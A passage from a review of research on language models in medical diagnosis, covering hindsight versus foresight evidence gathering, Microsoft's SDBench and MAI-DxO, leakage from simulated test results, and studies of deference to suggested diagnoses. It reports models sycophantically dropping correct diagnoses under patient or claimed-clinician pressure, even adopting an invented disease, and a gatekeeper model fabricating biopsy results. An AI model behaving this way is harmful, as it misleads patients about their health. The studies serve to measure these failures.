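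The paper is also inconsistent about its main model, which is GPT-5.5 in the main text but DeepSeek V3.2 in the appendices, where GPT-5.5 is the grader. DeepSeek V3.2 is almost certainly correct, since the appendices give its exact settings and list GPT-5.5 among the alternatives in the robustness checks.

DeepSeek V3.2 seems to be weak at choosing what to ask. In a preliminary comparison of ten models, it had the lowest accuracy when it had to ask for evidence (63.0%), while GPT-5.5 reached 75.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.9%. Across all ten models, accuracy was 91.0% with the full case, 74.2% in foresight and 86.5% in hindsight, a gap of only 12 points between the last two. That comparison used looser rules, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the table.

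Ling also ran four models on the same 59 cases, with three requests each. The gap between foresight and hindsight was 23.7 points for GLM 5.2, 20.3 for DeepSeek V3.2, 18.6 for GPT-5.5 and 8.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's gap could be due to chance. DeepSeek's gap was about half the 40 points it had on the full set of cases. The direction of the gap is fairly consistent, but its size depends a lot on the model and the cases.

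### Good questions that got no answer

One of Ling's examples is a 22-year-old man whose right ring finger has been painful and swollen for two days. He has "jersey finger", a torn tendon. After six requests, the model had his blood pressure and the findings that the swelling was getting worse, the last joint was tender, and an X-ray showed swollen soft tissue. It diagnosed an infected joint. In hindsight, it picked out two other items, that the finger had caught in another player's jersey and that he could not bend the fingertip. With those two items, it gave the right diagnosis.

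Ling correctly presents this as a failure to obtain the useful evidence, but the model had asked for both items. Its third request covered the finger's appearance and range of motion, and the program returned the finding of a tender joint again. Its sixth covered fever and injury, and the program found no match. A real patient asked that question would probably have mentioned the jersey.

The program scores each item by how many words it shares with the request, adds a small bonus if the type of evidence matches, and returns the top-scoring item, even if the model already has it. A request for a blood count in the same case returned the blood pressure. Ling acknowledges that a match can be clinically weak.

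This affects the study's figures on wasted requests. Of the 1,086 requests in the first six turns, 58.7% returned a new item, 25.3% returned one the model already had, and 16.0% returned nothing. The share that returned a new item fell from 90.6% at the first request to 41.4% at the sixth. The model must have caused some of the repeats, but the figures measure the model and the matching program together.

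Ling tried to rule out poor matching by replacing free-text requests with a menu of 103 possible questions and tests. In 120 cases, accuracy after three requests was 31.7% both with and without the menu, compared with 75.0% in hindsight. However, each menu choice went through the same matching program, so the experiment does little to rule out poor matching. In a case of lupus, the model chose a skin examination three times in a row and the program found nothing, although the case described a butterfly-shaped rash on the cheeks. The program found the rash only when the model chose the history of the skin problem instead.

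The same flaw may explain an odd pattern after failed requests. When the program had found nothing, a second request of the same type produced a new item in 17 of 26 cases, while a request of another type did so in 34 of 123. When the program had repeated an item, switching to another type worked better (76 of 153, against 7 of 41 for the same type). Rewording a question may have given the program different words to match. Ling did not assign models to switch or stay, so other differences between the requests could also explain the pattern.

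### What hindsight can and cannot show

Even with a perfect simulator, it would be unfair to judge a doctor or a model by hindsight. Suppose that ten questions each have a one-in-ten chance of uncovering the decisive fact. Only someone who has already read the case would know which one to ask first. A doctor or model without that knowledge may ask several of the others first, and those choices are no worse given the information available at the time. Ling accepts this point and does not treat the whole gap as avoidable.

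A separate test on 200 cases from EviMed, a benchmark in which a model plays the patient, gives a better idea of how much is avoidable. With up to 16 turns per case, DeepSeek V3.2 was right in 23.5% of cases using the benchmark's basic questioning method and in 38.0% using REFINE, a more elaborate method from the same benchmark. With evidence chosen in hindsight, it was right in 53.0%. REFINE therefore closed about half of the gap between basic questioning and hindsight selection without using the answers. It also uncovered more items of evidence per case (9.5 against 5.7), so the gain came from both more and different evidence.

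Liu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Inquiry-Diagnosis Relationship with Advanced Patient Simulators*, isolated the effect of the questions in another way. They had one model interview a simulated patient for up to five rounds and then gave the transcript to a different model for diagnosis. When o1-preview diagnosed after five rounds, its accuracy was 50.0% with questions from GPT-4o-mini, 48.1% with those from GPT-4o, and 43.9% with those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are old models and the differences are modest, but all five diagnosing models had relatively low accuracy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's transcripts.

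GPT-4o-mini was the weakest of the five at diagnosis, so skill at asking questions and skill at diagnosing don't necessarily go together. Interviews tended to go worse when the model used more of its questions on details of symptoms it already knew about, leaving fewer for other symptoms and past illnesses.

### Which evidence, and in what order

A model in Ling's foresight condition could do badly because it obtained too few items, the wrong ones, or the right ones late. To test the effect of quantity, Ling cut each hindsight list to the number of items the model had obtained for that case. After three requests, which yielded 2.09 items on average, accuracy was 33.1% with the requested items and 63.0% with the same number chosen in hindsight. The shortage of items thus accounts for about 10 points of the 40-point gap, and most of the rest comes from which items the model obtained.

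Ling then used 100 of the cases to separate the choice of items from their order. The score for this experiment is an average over the first six steps:

score = (1/6N) × Σ Σ 1[diagnosis is right after step k]

The sums run over the N cases and over steps k = 1 to 6.

| Evidence shown to the model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Requested items, in the order they arrived | 34.3 |
| The same requested items, most useful first | 43.7 |
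| Items chosen in hindsight, most useful first | 70.3 |
| The same hindsight items, in reverse order | 44.3 |

Re-ranking the requested items raised the score by about 9 points, and replacing them with the hindsight items raised it by another 27. The second gain is partly due to quantity, because the hindsight list supplies six items while six requests usually yielded fewer. (If a list ran out, the last diagnosis counted for the remaining steps.)

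Reversing the order of the hindsight items lowered the score by 26 points, but this score rewards early disclosure by construction. If a single item settles a case and comes first, the model is right at all six steps and scores 100%. If that item comes last, the model is right only at the sixth step and scores 17%, even though it ends with the same evidence and the same diagnosis. The 26-point drop shows that presenting good evidence earlier leads to the right diagnosis sooner, which matters if a conversation may end early. It doesn't show that the order changed the final answer, and MedEVM's reordering experiment suggests that such an effect is small.

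One possible exception is the case of a 44-year-old woman with a long-standing lump on her shin, a harmless growth called a dermatofibroma. The model learned that shaving irritated the lump, that it did not hurt, and where it was, but never received the most useful item, that the lump dimples when pressed. In the original order, the model was wrong at every step, even with all three items. With the same items re-ranked, it was right once it had all three. That could be a true order effect or ordinary inconsistency, since in Ling's repeat tests about one answer in ten changed between right and wrong with no change in the evidence.

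Ling also tested whether supplying a missing item would correct a wrong diagnosis. Among 114 cases the model had misdiagnosed after three requests, adding the top hindsight item corrected 16.7%, while adding another unseen item from the same case corrected 5.3%. In a later, very similar experiment with 95 cases, the figures were 47.4% and 10.5%. The two results are hard to reconcile, but in both, most diagnoses stayed wrong even after the model received the item it had ranked as the best evidence.

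The rescue experiment also tests early and late evidence more directly than the averaged score does. In 33 cases, Ling added the top item after the first, third, sixth, ninth or twelfth request. Its advantage over the control item was 45.5 points after the first request and 36.4 after the twelfth, a difference that chance could easily explain in so few cases.

Sometimes the useful evidence was easy to obtain. A 50-year-old man had a two-month cough caused by Valley fever, a fungal infection found in the deserts of the American Southwest. The top-ranked item of evidence was a tissue sample showing the fungus. The second was that he had been hiking near Phoenix, and adding that fact alone also produced the right diagnosis at all five points tested.

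### Microsoft's benchmark with a price on every test

In Ling's experiment, a biopsy and a question about hiking each use one turn and carry no other penalty. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, assigned a price to each test. Their Microsoft team built the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench) from 304 teaching cases that the New England Journal of Medicine published between 2017 and 2025. The journal selects these cases because they are difficult and instructive.

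A case opens with two or three sentences describing a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman whose sore throat and bleeding around one tonsil have not improved with antibiotics. The model, or a physician typing into the same system, can then ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

Another language model, the gatekeeper (OpenAI's o4-mini), has the full case, including the correct diagnosis. It answers only what the model or physician being tested asks, refuses vague requests and does not interpret results. The model or physician must order the exact test to get a finding that settles the diagnosis. If the published case lacks a requested result, the gatekeeper generates one that fits the rest of the case and does not label it as generated.

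Tests cost what one large US health system charged in 2023, and a run of questions counts as one $300 visit. The prices are rough, but they discourage ordering everything. A third model, o3, grades the diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct and means that treatment would be largely unchanged. Nori and colleagues had physicians regrade 112 diagnoses, and their grades agreed well with o3's. In most of the few disagreements, o3 had graded too strictly.

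### MAI-DxO and the physicians

The researchers also built the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which has a single language model play five doctors who debate each step:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, with probabilities.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that would best distinguish between them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for contradictory evidence and for tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong.
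- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and rejects expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist checks the test names and the consistency of the reasoning.

The panel then agrees to ask questions, order tests or, if it is certain enough, commit to a diagnosis. In the version with a budget, the panel is also told what the tests will cost and can cancel them. In the ensemble version, several panels work on the case separately and another panel chooses among their diagnoses.

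For comparison, 21 physicians from the US and UK worked on the 56 most recent cases and completed an average of 36 each. They had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists.

| Who diagnosed | Right diagnoses (%) | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9 | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3 | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9 | $2,396 |
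| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9 | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, ensemble | 85.5 | $7,184 |

The AI systems were scored on all 304 cases and the physicians on only 56. This did not favour the AI systems, which tended to do better on those 56. Memorisation of the published articles is also unlikely to explain the AI results, since most of the 56 cases appeared after the models' training data ended.

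Most of MAI-DxO's lead over the physicians comes from o3 itself. Adding the panel raised o3's accuracy by 3.3 points, which could be due to chance, but it also cut the cost of tests by 40%. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel, and the average gain across models was 11 points.

When the researchers read cases in which o3 and the panel disagreed, o3 often seemed to stick to its first impression. In one, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Unaided, o3 suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. From the start, the panel considered poisons available in the hospital and asked about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, a test confirmed it, and the total cost was $795. The case illustrates how much an early question can save, but the researchers do not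 report how often the panel made such a difference.

### Whether the comparison with physicians was fair

Nori and colleagues barred the physicians from using search engines, language models or other online medical sources because the cases are online and a search might have turned up the answer. The rule also took away tools that doctors use every day. A later version of the study, published in *Science* in October 2026, addresses this objection. According to the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), doctors were right in 22% of the cases without references and 36% with textbooks and web search, while MAI-DxO reached 83%. Access to references helped the doctors, but it closed less than a quarter of the gap between them and MAI-DxO.

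The doctors in the *Science* study were still internists and generalists. As 박 notes, citing the news site TechCrunch, hospitals would normally pass such cases to specialists or a team. Nori and colleagues had made a similar point and asked whether AI should be compared with one physician or a whole hospital. Their result supports the claim that MAI-DxO outperforms a generalist working alone on a case outside the generalist's usual practice, but it is still unknown how it compares with the team that would actually treat the patient.

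The choice of cases is a bigger problem for using such a system with the public. None of the 304 patients was healthy or had a harmless illness. The physician Dominic Ng, quoted in a New Savanna blog post (2025), objected that most sore throats are viral and that nobody knows whether the system would order biopsies to be safe. When nearly every patient in a collection has something unusual, a system does better by giving rare diseases high prior probabilities. By Bayes' rule, those same priors would produce false alarms in a general practice. Nori and colleagues concede that they could not measure false alarms.

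The *Science* version adds cases from US emergency departments. MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% correctly and doctors 47%. These cases are closer to ordinary practice, but the patients had all been admitted, so the many people a doctor would examine and send home are left out. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) also reports that the results depended heavily on the underlying model and that the gains were limited in emergency cases. Those gains are presumably the panel's over a model working alone, since the lead over doctors was large.

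### Invented results and helpful summaries

Nori and colleagues originally programmed the gatekeeper to answer "Not Available" when a result was missing. They found that this answer showed the model or physician which lines of inquiry were off track, and it also discouraged reasonable ones. Having the gatekeeper invent the result removes that clue but may introduce another, because the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its responses flagged eight as possibly problematic and concluded that none revealed the diagnosis.

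One published transcript shows why the concern remains. A 63-year-old woman had breathlessness, swelling and thickened tissue around her heart and kidneys. MAI-DxO proposed Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder of white blood cells, as a possible diagnosis and listed the biopsy pattern that would prove it. When it ordered the biopsy, the gatekeeper generated a made-up result with exactly that pattern. The gatekeeper also made up leg X-rays showing the bone changes that the panel had described as typical. If the diagnosis is correct, a real biopsy might well have looked the same. But the deciding evidence came from a program that had access to the answer, and a reviewer who checks only whether the result is plausible would have no reason to flag it.

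Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured this kind of leak with the records of 27,489 emergency admissions. They trained a simple statistical program to guess the diagnosis from real laboratory results, then gave it results invented by language models. If the diagnosis leaked into the invented results, the program should have guessed better when the simulator was given the diagnosis, but the difference was at most 1.4 percentage points. Results from gatekeeper-style simulators carried only 16% to 62% of the diagnostic information in real ones.

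This is reassuring about blood tests, but the experiment did not include o4-mini or invented biopsies. A further exploratory analysis also suggested that gatekeepers could still raise the scores of models that relied on laboratory results.

Zhu and colleagues found a much larger effect from the text that introduces the patient. Four language models used only that text to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses. They were right in 25.4% of cases when the text came mainly from the triage record and the patient's earlier history, 39.7% when it was a benchmark-style summary written with access to the discharge notes, and 45.3% when it was the history section of the discharge notes. Someone who knows the diagnosis tends to include the details that turned out to matter. Removing the names of diseases did not shrink the gap in accuracy.

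Hindsight doesn't explain all of that gap, because the triage record lacks the fuller history that a doctor would have taken on arrival. SDBench may still have the same problem. One of its openings describes a man with fever and respiratory failure and gives a single blood value, an unusually high proportion of red cells, which a doctor meeting him would have had to pick out from a page of results. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the more helpful summaries raised the scores of six question-asking systems but barely changed their ranking, so comparisons between systems are probably more reliable than the scores.

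### Tests on hospital records

A rival team ran MAI-DxO independently while testing its own system, *GraphDx* (2026). On exam-style cases, MAI-DxO scored 8.05 with DeepSeek-V3 as the underlying model and 5.38 with the smaller Llama-3.3. On hospital records, its scores were lower and less consistent, and with DeepSeek-V3 its tests cost $1,497, compared with $340 for GraphDx. The team had an incentive to tune its own system more carefully than a competitor's. Still, MAI-DxO's dependence on a strong underlying model agrees with Begeek's account, though it seems to conflict with Nori and colleagues' finding that weaker models gained the most.

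Tests built from hospital records can also avoid invented results. Wu and Rus, for instance, had their program return "no recorded result" for a missing test and still charge for it. However, the missing result reveals that the treating doctors saw no need for the test, which is the clue Nori and colleagues wanted to avoid giving.

On ordinary hospital conditions, recent models do fairly well at requesting evidence. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) includes a test with 10,000 admissions and 19 conditions, in which the model can ask for one part of the history or the examination of one part of the body. The larger models diagnosed 82–88% of cases correctly, compared with 51.3% for the very small Qwen3.5 2B. Most models still did worse than when they received all the information at once. The much older models tested by Hager and colleagues were right only about half the time, although they had just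 four conditions to tell apart. However, the cases in the new test come from discharge summaries, so hindsight in the text may have made them easier too.

These accuracy figures give every mistake the same weight, although missing a heart attack is far worse than missing a strained muscle. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) introduces a test based on real emergency visits for chest pain that reports the rate of dangerous misses alongside accuracy and cost. The model starts with what the triage nurse recorded, incurs a cost for each medical test or examination, and decides when it has enough evidence to stop.

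## Diagnoses suggested by other people during the conversation

People who consult a chatbot often come with a diagnosis from a website, a relative or a doctor. Such a diagnosis is someone's opinion about evidence the model may already have, whereas the misleading findings in MedEVM were new facts about the patient that did favour the wrong disease.

Another person's opinion can still deserve some weight, because readers make mistakes that a second reading can correct. For a reader who had already drawn everything possible from the evidence, the opinion would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and could be ignored. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) measured the benefit of combining opinions in 1,572 online teaching cases. Individual physicians and medical students had the right diagnosis among their top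 three in 62.5% of cases, and the pooled lists of nine had it in 85.6%. Their agreement was informative because the nine had worked independently. If eight had merely repeated the ninth's guess, they would have added nothing to it.

A wrong opinion can also mislead trained people. Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, had physicians and students assess a mannequin simulating a patient with a heart attack. Some participants heard from the patient that his family doctor suspected a blood clot in the lung. Of the 23 physicians who heard this, 15 made the right diagnosis, compared with 20 of the 21 who heard no diagnosis. Among fourth-year students, 27% of those who heard the wrong diagnosis made the right one, compared with 92% of those who heard none. Of the 23 physicians who heard the wrong diagnosis, 21 either made the right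 one or ordered an electrocardiogram, which would probably have revealed the heart attack.

Those participants still had to collect the evidence, so the suggestion could also change what they looked for. Most of the experiments with language models avoid this by keeping the evidence the same and varying only the suggestion.

### Wrong options offered one at a time

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on MedQA, MedMCQA and clinical cases from JAMA journals. Its "stick-or-switch" test gives the whole question in the first message, with the right answer and one wrong option. Each later message offers another wrong option and asks the model to stick with its answer or switch. A wrong switch ends the conversation, so the model cannot correct it.

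The test gradually reveals answer options rather than patient facts, so it doesn't show how a model handles a history that arrives in pieces. The model is only asked to consider the new option, and no one in the conversation claims to believe it.

The score is the share of questions on which the model has held the target answer at every turn so far:

C(T) = (1/n) × Σ Π 1[the answer to question i at turn t is the target]

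The sum runs over the n questions and the product over turns 1 to T. A single lapse makes the product zero for that question. If the chance of switching is p at every turn, the formula reduces to (1 − p)^T. Over three turns, a 5% chance at each turn gives 0.95³, or 86%, and a 20% chance gives 51%.

In a second version, Guo and colleagues removed the right diagnosis and made "None of the above" the correct answer. They call choosing it abstention, although here it is not an admission of doubt. In a third version, they took models that had correctly chosen "None of the above" and showed them either the right diagnosis or another wrong one. The table gives MedQA results in percent for five of the models and the average of all 17.

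| Model | Right, all options at once | Right, options one by one | Kept "None of the above" | Accepted a wrong suggestion | Accepted the right suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 69.5 | 4.2 | 93.1 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 80.0 | 41.0 | 15.4 | 92.0 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 72.4 | 70.8 | 33.8 | 28.7 | 85.0 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 73.6 | 56.3 | 32.7 | 38.5 | 91.8 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 70.2 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 49.2 | 47.7 |
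| Average of 17 | 57.4 | 41.0 | 25.0 | 36.3 | 65.7 |

Accuracy fell by 16.4 points on average, but much of this came from three Qwen-3 models, which lost 52 to 64 points each. The other 14 models lost about 7.5 points on average, and GPT-5.2 lost less than one. On the two other datasets, the same three Qwen-3 models finished at around 13%, close to the 12.5% expected from tossing a coin at each of three turns. This may reflect trouble with the format more than deference to a suggestion.

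The reported 32.4-point fall in correct abstention is harder to interpret. Every model's starting figure in that comparison is identical to its starting accuracy in the first version, so the researchers seem to have subtracted a final abstention rate from an accuracy rate. Elsewhere they report that several models, including large ones, chose "None of the above" no more often than chance even when they saw all the options at once. The final abstention rates don't depend on the starting figures, and they are low. GPT-4o kept the correct "None of the above" in only 41.0% of MedQA questions and 19.2% of the JAMA cases.

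Guo and colleagues also conclude that models that first abstained accept right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, which they call blind switching. This describes the three Qwen-3 models and the two smallest models well. Averaged across all models, however, the acceptance rates on MedQA were 65.7% for right suggestions and 36.3% for wrong ones, and GPT-5.2 fits the description even less. On the harder JAMA cases, though, GPT-5.2 accepted 20.1% of wrong suggestions and GPT-4o accepted 53.0%.

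How much harm this does depends on how often the suggestions are right. If one in ten were right, then at the MedQA rates, about seven in ten of GPT-5.2's switches would lead to the right diagnosis, compared with only one in six of the average model's.

### Diagnosis without a list

In *ROUNDS*, Fang and colleagues revealed the facts of MINT's 1,035 cases over several turns and asked for a diagnosis only after the last turn. Seven models averaged 76.9% accuracy with answer options and 57.0% without them. The gap was widest on the publicly available skin cases (79.7% vs. 44.3%) and narrowest on MedMCQA (85.7% vs. 71.6%). The two formats also differed in their instructions and scoring, so the lack of answer options may not explain the whole gap.

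The scoring probably makes the gap look too small. When simple text matching was inconclusive for an open-ended answer, GPT-5-mini decided which of the original options, if any, meant the same thing. Two resident physicians did the same for 70 diagnoses and agreed with GPT-5-mini in 80.7% of their ratings. In nearly all the disagreements, GPT-5-mini had accepted a match that the physicians rejected. They confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted and found just one valid match among those it had rejected.

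For GPT-5-mini's own diagnoses, accuracy is 50.0% with text matching alone and 75.9% with the grader's added matches. If physicians would confirm about the same share of those added matches, the true accuracy is closer to 68%.

### Neighbours, clinicians and panels

After the model gave its diagnosis, Fang and colleagues sent one more message that named a wrong disease and asked the model to reconsider. One version attributed this diagnosis to several experienced clinicians who had independently reviewed the case, and another to several neighbours with no medical training. A third version described a panel of five clinicians, of whom one to four supported the right diagnosis and the rest the wrong one. The models could abstain in every version. The table shows the percentage of final answers that were right.

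| Model | No advice | Neighbours, wrong | Clinicians, wrong | Panel, 1 of 5 right | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 72.9 | 72.8 | 58.7 | 64.3 | 72.2 | 82.3 | 90.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.2 | 54.9 | 50.2 | 68.1 | 70.2 | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.6 | 43.8 | 37.8 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 47.1 | 51.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | 61.4 | 61.8 | 25.0 | 39.9 | 53.1 | 74.9 | 87.3 |
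| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 44.7 | 40.6 | 20.9 | 42.4 | 48.2 | 60.5 | 80.7 |
| Med42-70B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 20.1 | 41.7 | 64.5 | 75.0 | 85.4 |
| Med42-8B | 46.2 | 42.3 | 7.7 | 19.8 | 37.5 | 55.0 | 84.7 |

Diagnoses suggested by neighbours lowered accuracy only slightly. Those suggested by clinicians lowered it further than the neighbours' did in every model, by 4.6 points for GPT-OSS-20B and up to 38.2 points for Med42-70B. The four models adapted to medicine lost the most accuracy.

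The messages also differed in wording. The clinicians had reviewed the case independently and "concluded" that it was the disease, while the neighbours "agreed that they think" it was. In a control with GPT-5-mini, the researchers kept the conversation and wording the same and changed only the description of the source. Accuracy was 64.9% with clinicians and 71.8% with lay people. This seven-point gap is about half the size of the one in the main experiment, so the stated source matters, but how certain the message sounds probably does too.

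The option to abstain didn't help much. After receiving the clinicians' advice, GPT-5-mini replaced 116 correct diagnoses with wrong ones and withdrew another 43 without giving a new one. In 87.9% of the 116 cases, the new diagnosis was the one the clinicians had suggested.

Some of this deference would be sensible in real life. A model that is right 58% of the time would often do well to follow several experienced clinicians who had reviewed a case independently and agreed. The clinicians in this version of the experiment are always wrong, so a model loses points for reasonable deference as well as for gullibility. The larger problem in practice is that a chatbot cannot check a user's claim that several doctors agree.

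The panels are a better test of whether models weigh opinions sensibly. If each clinician's vote is independent and has a likelihood ratio of 3, a three-to-two split favours the majority's diagnosis by 3 to 1, and a four-to-one split favours it by 27 to 1. The size of the majority should therefore matter as well as its direction, and accuracy did rise with each additional vote for the right diagnosis in all seven models.

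But a panel also mentions the right diagnosis, which turns an open-ended question into a choice between two diseases. To separate this effect from that of the votes, Fang and colleagues named both diseases without giving any votes. GPT-5-mini scored 82.9%, compared with 59.4% when the message named only the wrong disease. When the message added that one of five clinicians supported the right diagnosis, the score fell to 62.4%, and with four supporters it rose to 90.0%. The votes therefore had a large effect of their own, although the facts about the patient had not changed.

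The wording of the panel's opinions affected the accuracy of one newer model, Qwen3.8-27B. When only one clinician favoured the right diagnosis, the model was right in 46.0% of 200 cases if a single sentence summarised the votes and in 63.8% if each clinician spoke separately. In a small trial with 50 cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in 62% of cases when one clinician supported the right diagnosis and in 96% when four did, and it never abstained.

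### Patients who argue for a diagnosis

Researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, measured it in open-ended diagnosis with nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. A model read one of 1,391 complete cases and ranked its five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then spent three turns arguing for a disease without adding any symptoms or results. The disease could be a close alternative, an unrelated illness or one the researchers had made up. (In other versions, the patient blamed an unrelated organ or named the correct diagnosis.)

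In one conversation, a 60-year-old glass worker had been breathless for a year and had a chest X-ray typical of silicosis, a lung disease caused by inhaling silica dust. Gemma-3-27B ranked silicosis first with the highest confidence. The patient objected that this would destroy his life and asked whether it could be "Vorliera syndrome", which doesn't exist. The model moved Vorliera syndrome to the top of its list, adding a real lung disease in brackets after the name. One turn later, it gave Vorliera syndrome the highest confidence.

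Across the nine models, a wrong disease suggested by the patient became the leading diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations. When the suggested disease was a close alternative to the correct one, the rate was 32.1% overall, 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. When the disease was invented, Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted it, GPT-5.6 Luna adopted it in 2.8% of conversations, and Gemma-3-27B adopted it in half.

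Models changed their leading diagnosis even more often when the patient expressed doubt without naming a disease. They did so in 65.0% of those conversations, compared with about 16% when the patient asked only practical questions. Even Claude Sonnet 5 changed its leading diagnosis in 48% of them. One possible reason is that a model that treats the doubt as a sign of error has to look for another diagnosis, whereas it can examine and reject a named disease. When the patient did name a disease, most changes came after the first objection, so a patient need not be especially persistent.

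Eight of the nine models adopted a correct suggestion more often than any kind of wrong one, so they weren't simply agreeing with everything. For Gemma-3-27B, however, the gap between a correct suggestion and a close alternative was only 1.4 points. On the MedQA cases, accuracy still fell considerably when the patient argued for a close alternative, by 11.6 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 12.0 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The models might have resisted wrong suggestions better with extended reasoning, which the researchers had switched off.

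Medical training appeared to help here, contrary to the impression from *ROUNDS*. MedGemma-27B changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations about a close alternative, against 79.2% for Gemma-3-27B, which shares its base model. This comparison is fairer than the one in *ROUNDS*, which compares models that differ in many other ways. Medical training may also make a model firmer with patients and more deferential to doctors, but neither study tested both effects on matched models.

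Claims of expertise also mattered outside diagnosis. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials on 500 general medical questions with five models that anyone can download. When a user challenged a correct answer with a false claim, the model's odds of giving in were 2.62 times as high if the user was presented as a physician rather than a layperson. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o abandoned correct diagnoses under sustained pressure, particularly appeals to authority and misleading logic.

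The models Ping and colleagues tested gave in to 7.0% of challenges that followed an answer and 2.5% of false claims in the opening question. The two rates aren't quite comparable because the first covers only conversations in which the model had already answered correctly. Citing several invented sources raised the rate from 2.0% to 3.1% in the opening question but lowered it from 8.7% to 5.7% in a later challenge. This may be because the models spent more of their written reasoning examining the fake evidence when they had already given an answer.

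### Separating the conversation from the diagnosis

A patient who is convinced of a diagnosis may also describe the symptoms differently. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) simulated this with 1,273 MedQA questions. GPT-4o-mini played either a neutral patient or one who believed in a plausible wrong answer. The biased patient emphasized details that fitted the belief and played down the others, but did not omit them. After three rounds of conversation, the tested model chose among the four answer options.

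In another test, one model talked to the patient, and then o1-mini, an older OpenAI model built for step-by-step reasoning, read the transcript and chose the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model talking to the patient | Neutral patient | Biased patient | Neutral, o1-mini answers | Biased, o1-mini answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 | 73.8 | 85.2 | 72.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 | 65.8 | 81.0 | 75.5 |
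| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5 | 47.5 | 77.8 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 48.5 | 78.5 | 67.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.0 | 25.0 | 78.5 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 | 35.5 | 78.3 | 65.8 |

The biased patient lowered accuracy by 7 to 39 percentage points, and between 47% and 81% of the resulting errors matched the patient's belief. Zuo and colleagues compare this with the one third expected if errors were random. But they had picked the most tempting wrong option as the patient's belief, and models would choose that option in more than a third of their errors even without the patient's bias. They also describe their patient as an unusually strong case of bias, so accuracy may fall less with most real patients.

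Prompting the models to look out for patient bias did not reliably improve accuracy, which changed by between −2.5 and +7.8 points. A simpler instruction to consider all relevant medical aspects raised every model's accuracy by 2.5 to 5.5 points.

Handing the transcript to o1-mini for diagnosis raised accuracy with biased patients by 10 to 39 points for five of the six models, and Zuo and colleagues recommend using separate models for conversation and diagnosis. However, the gain comes largely from using a better diagnostician, since accuracy rose with neutral patients too. When o1-mini held the conversation itself, it scored 87.2% with neutral patients and 85.1% with biased ones, a drop of 2.1 points. When it read the other models' transcripts, its accuracy fell by between 5.5 and 14.8 points with biased patients. The weaker models' replies may have reinforced the patient's account. On these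 figures, o1-mini did better when it also held the conversation, although a separate model for conversation might still be cheaper or more pleasant to talk to.

A transcript given to a model includes the patient's opinion. A trial with 70 physicians suggests that instructing the model to disregard it may not be enough. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, asked some of the physicians to paste a case into a version of GPT-4 together with their own answers. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that they influenced its analysis anyway. This finding was exploratory, made after the researcher running the sessions noticed the pattern. A safer way to get an independent second opinion is to give the model only the findings and record its diagnosis before it receives anyone else's.

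## The Oxford trial: members of the public consulting a chatbot

In most experiments so far, another program played the patient, and the researchers scored the model's answer. Outside the laboratory, a person with a symptom decides what to type, reads the reply and chooses whether to stay at home or call an ambulance. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run from the University of Oxford, that measured this choice. People who used a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people who used their ordinary sources, mostly internet searches. The chatbot users were worse at naming a condition that could explain the symptoms.

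### How the trial worked

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 UK adults online between August and October 2024. They assigned 340 participants to GPT-4o, 343 to Llama 3, 314 to Command R+ (which searches the internet before it replies) and 301 to a control group. They matched each group to the make-up of the UK population. Participants with a chatbot did not know which one they had. They had to send it at least one message about each case and could send as many as they liked. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or the National Health Service website.

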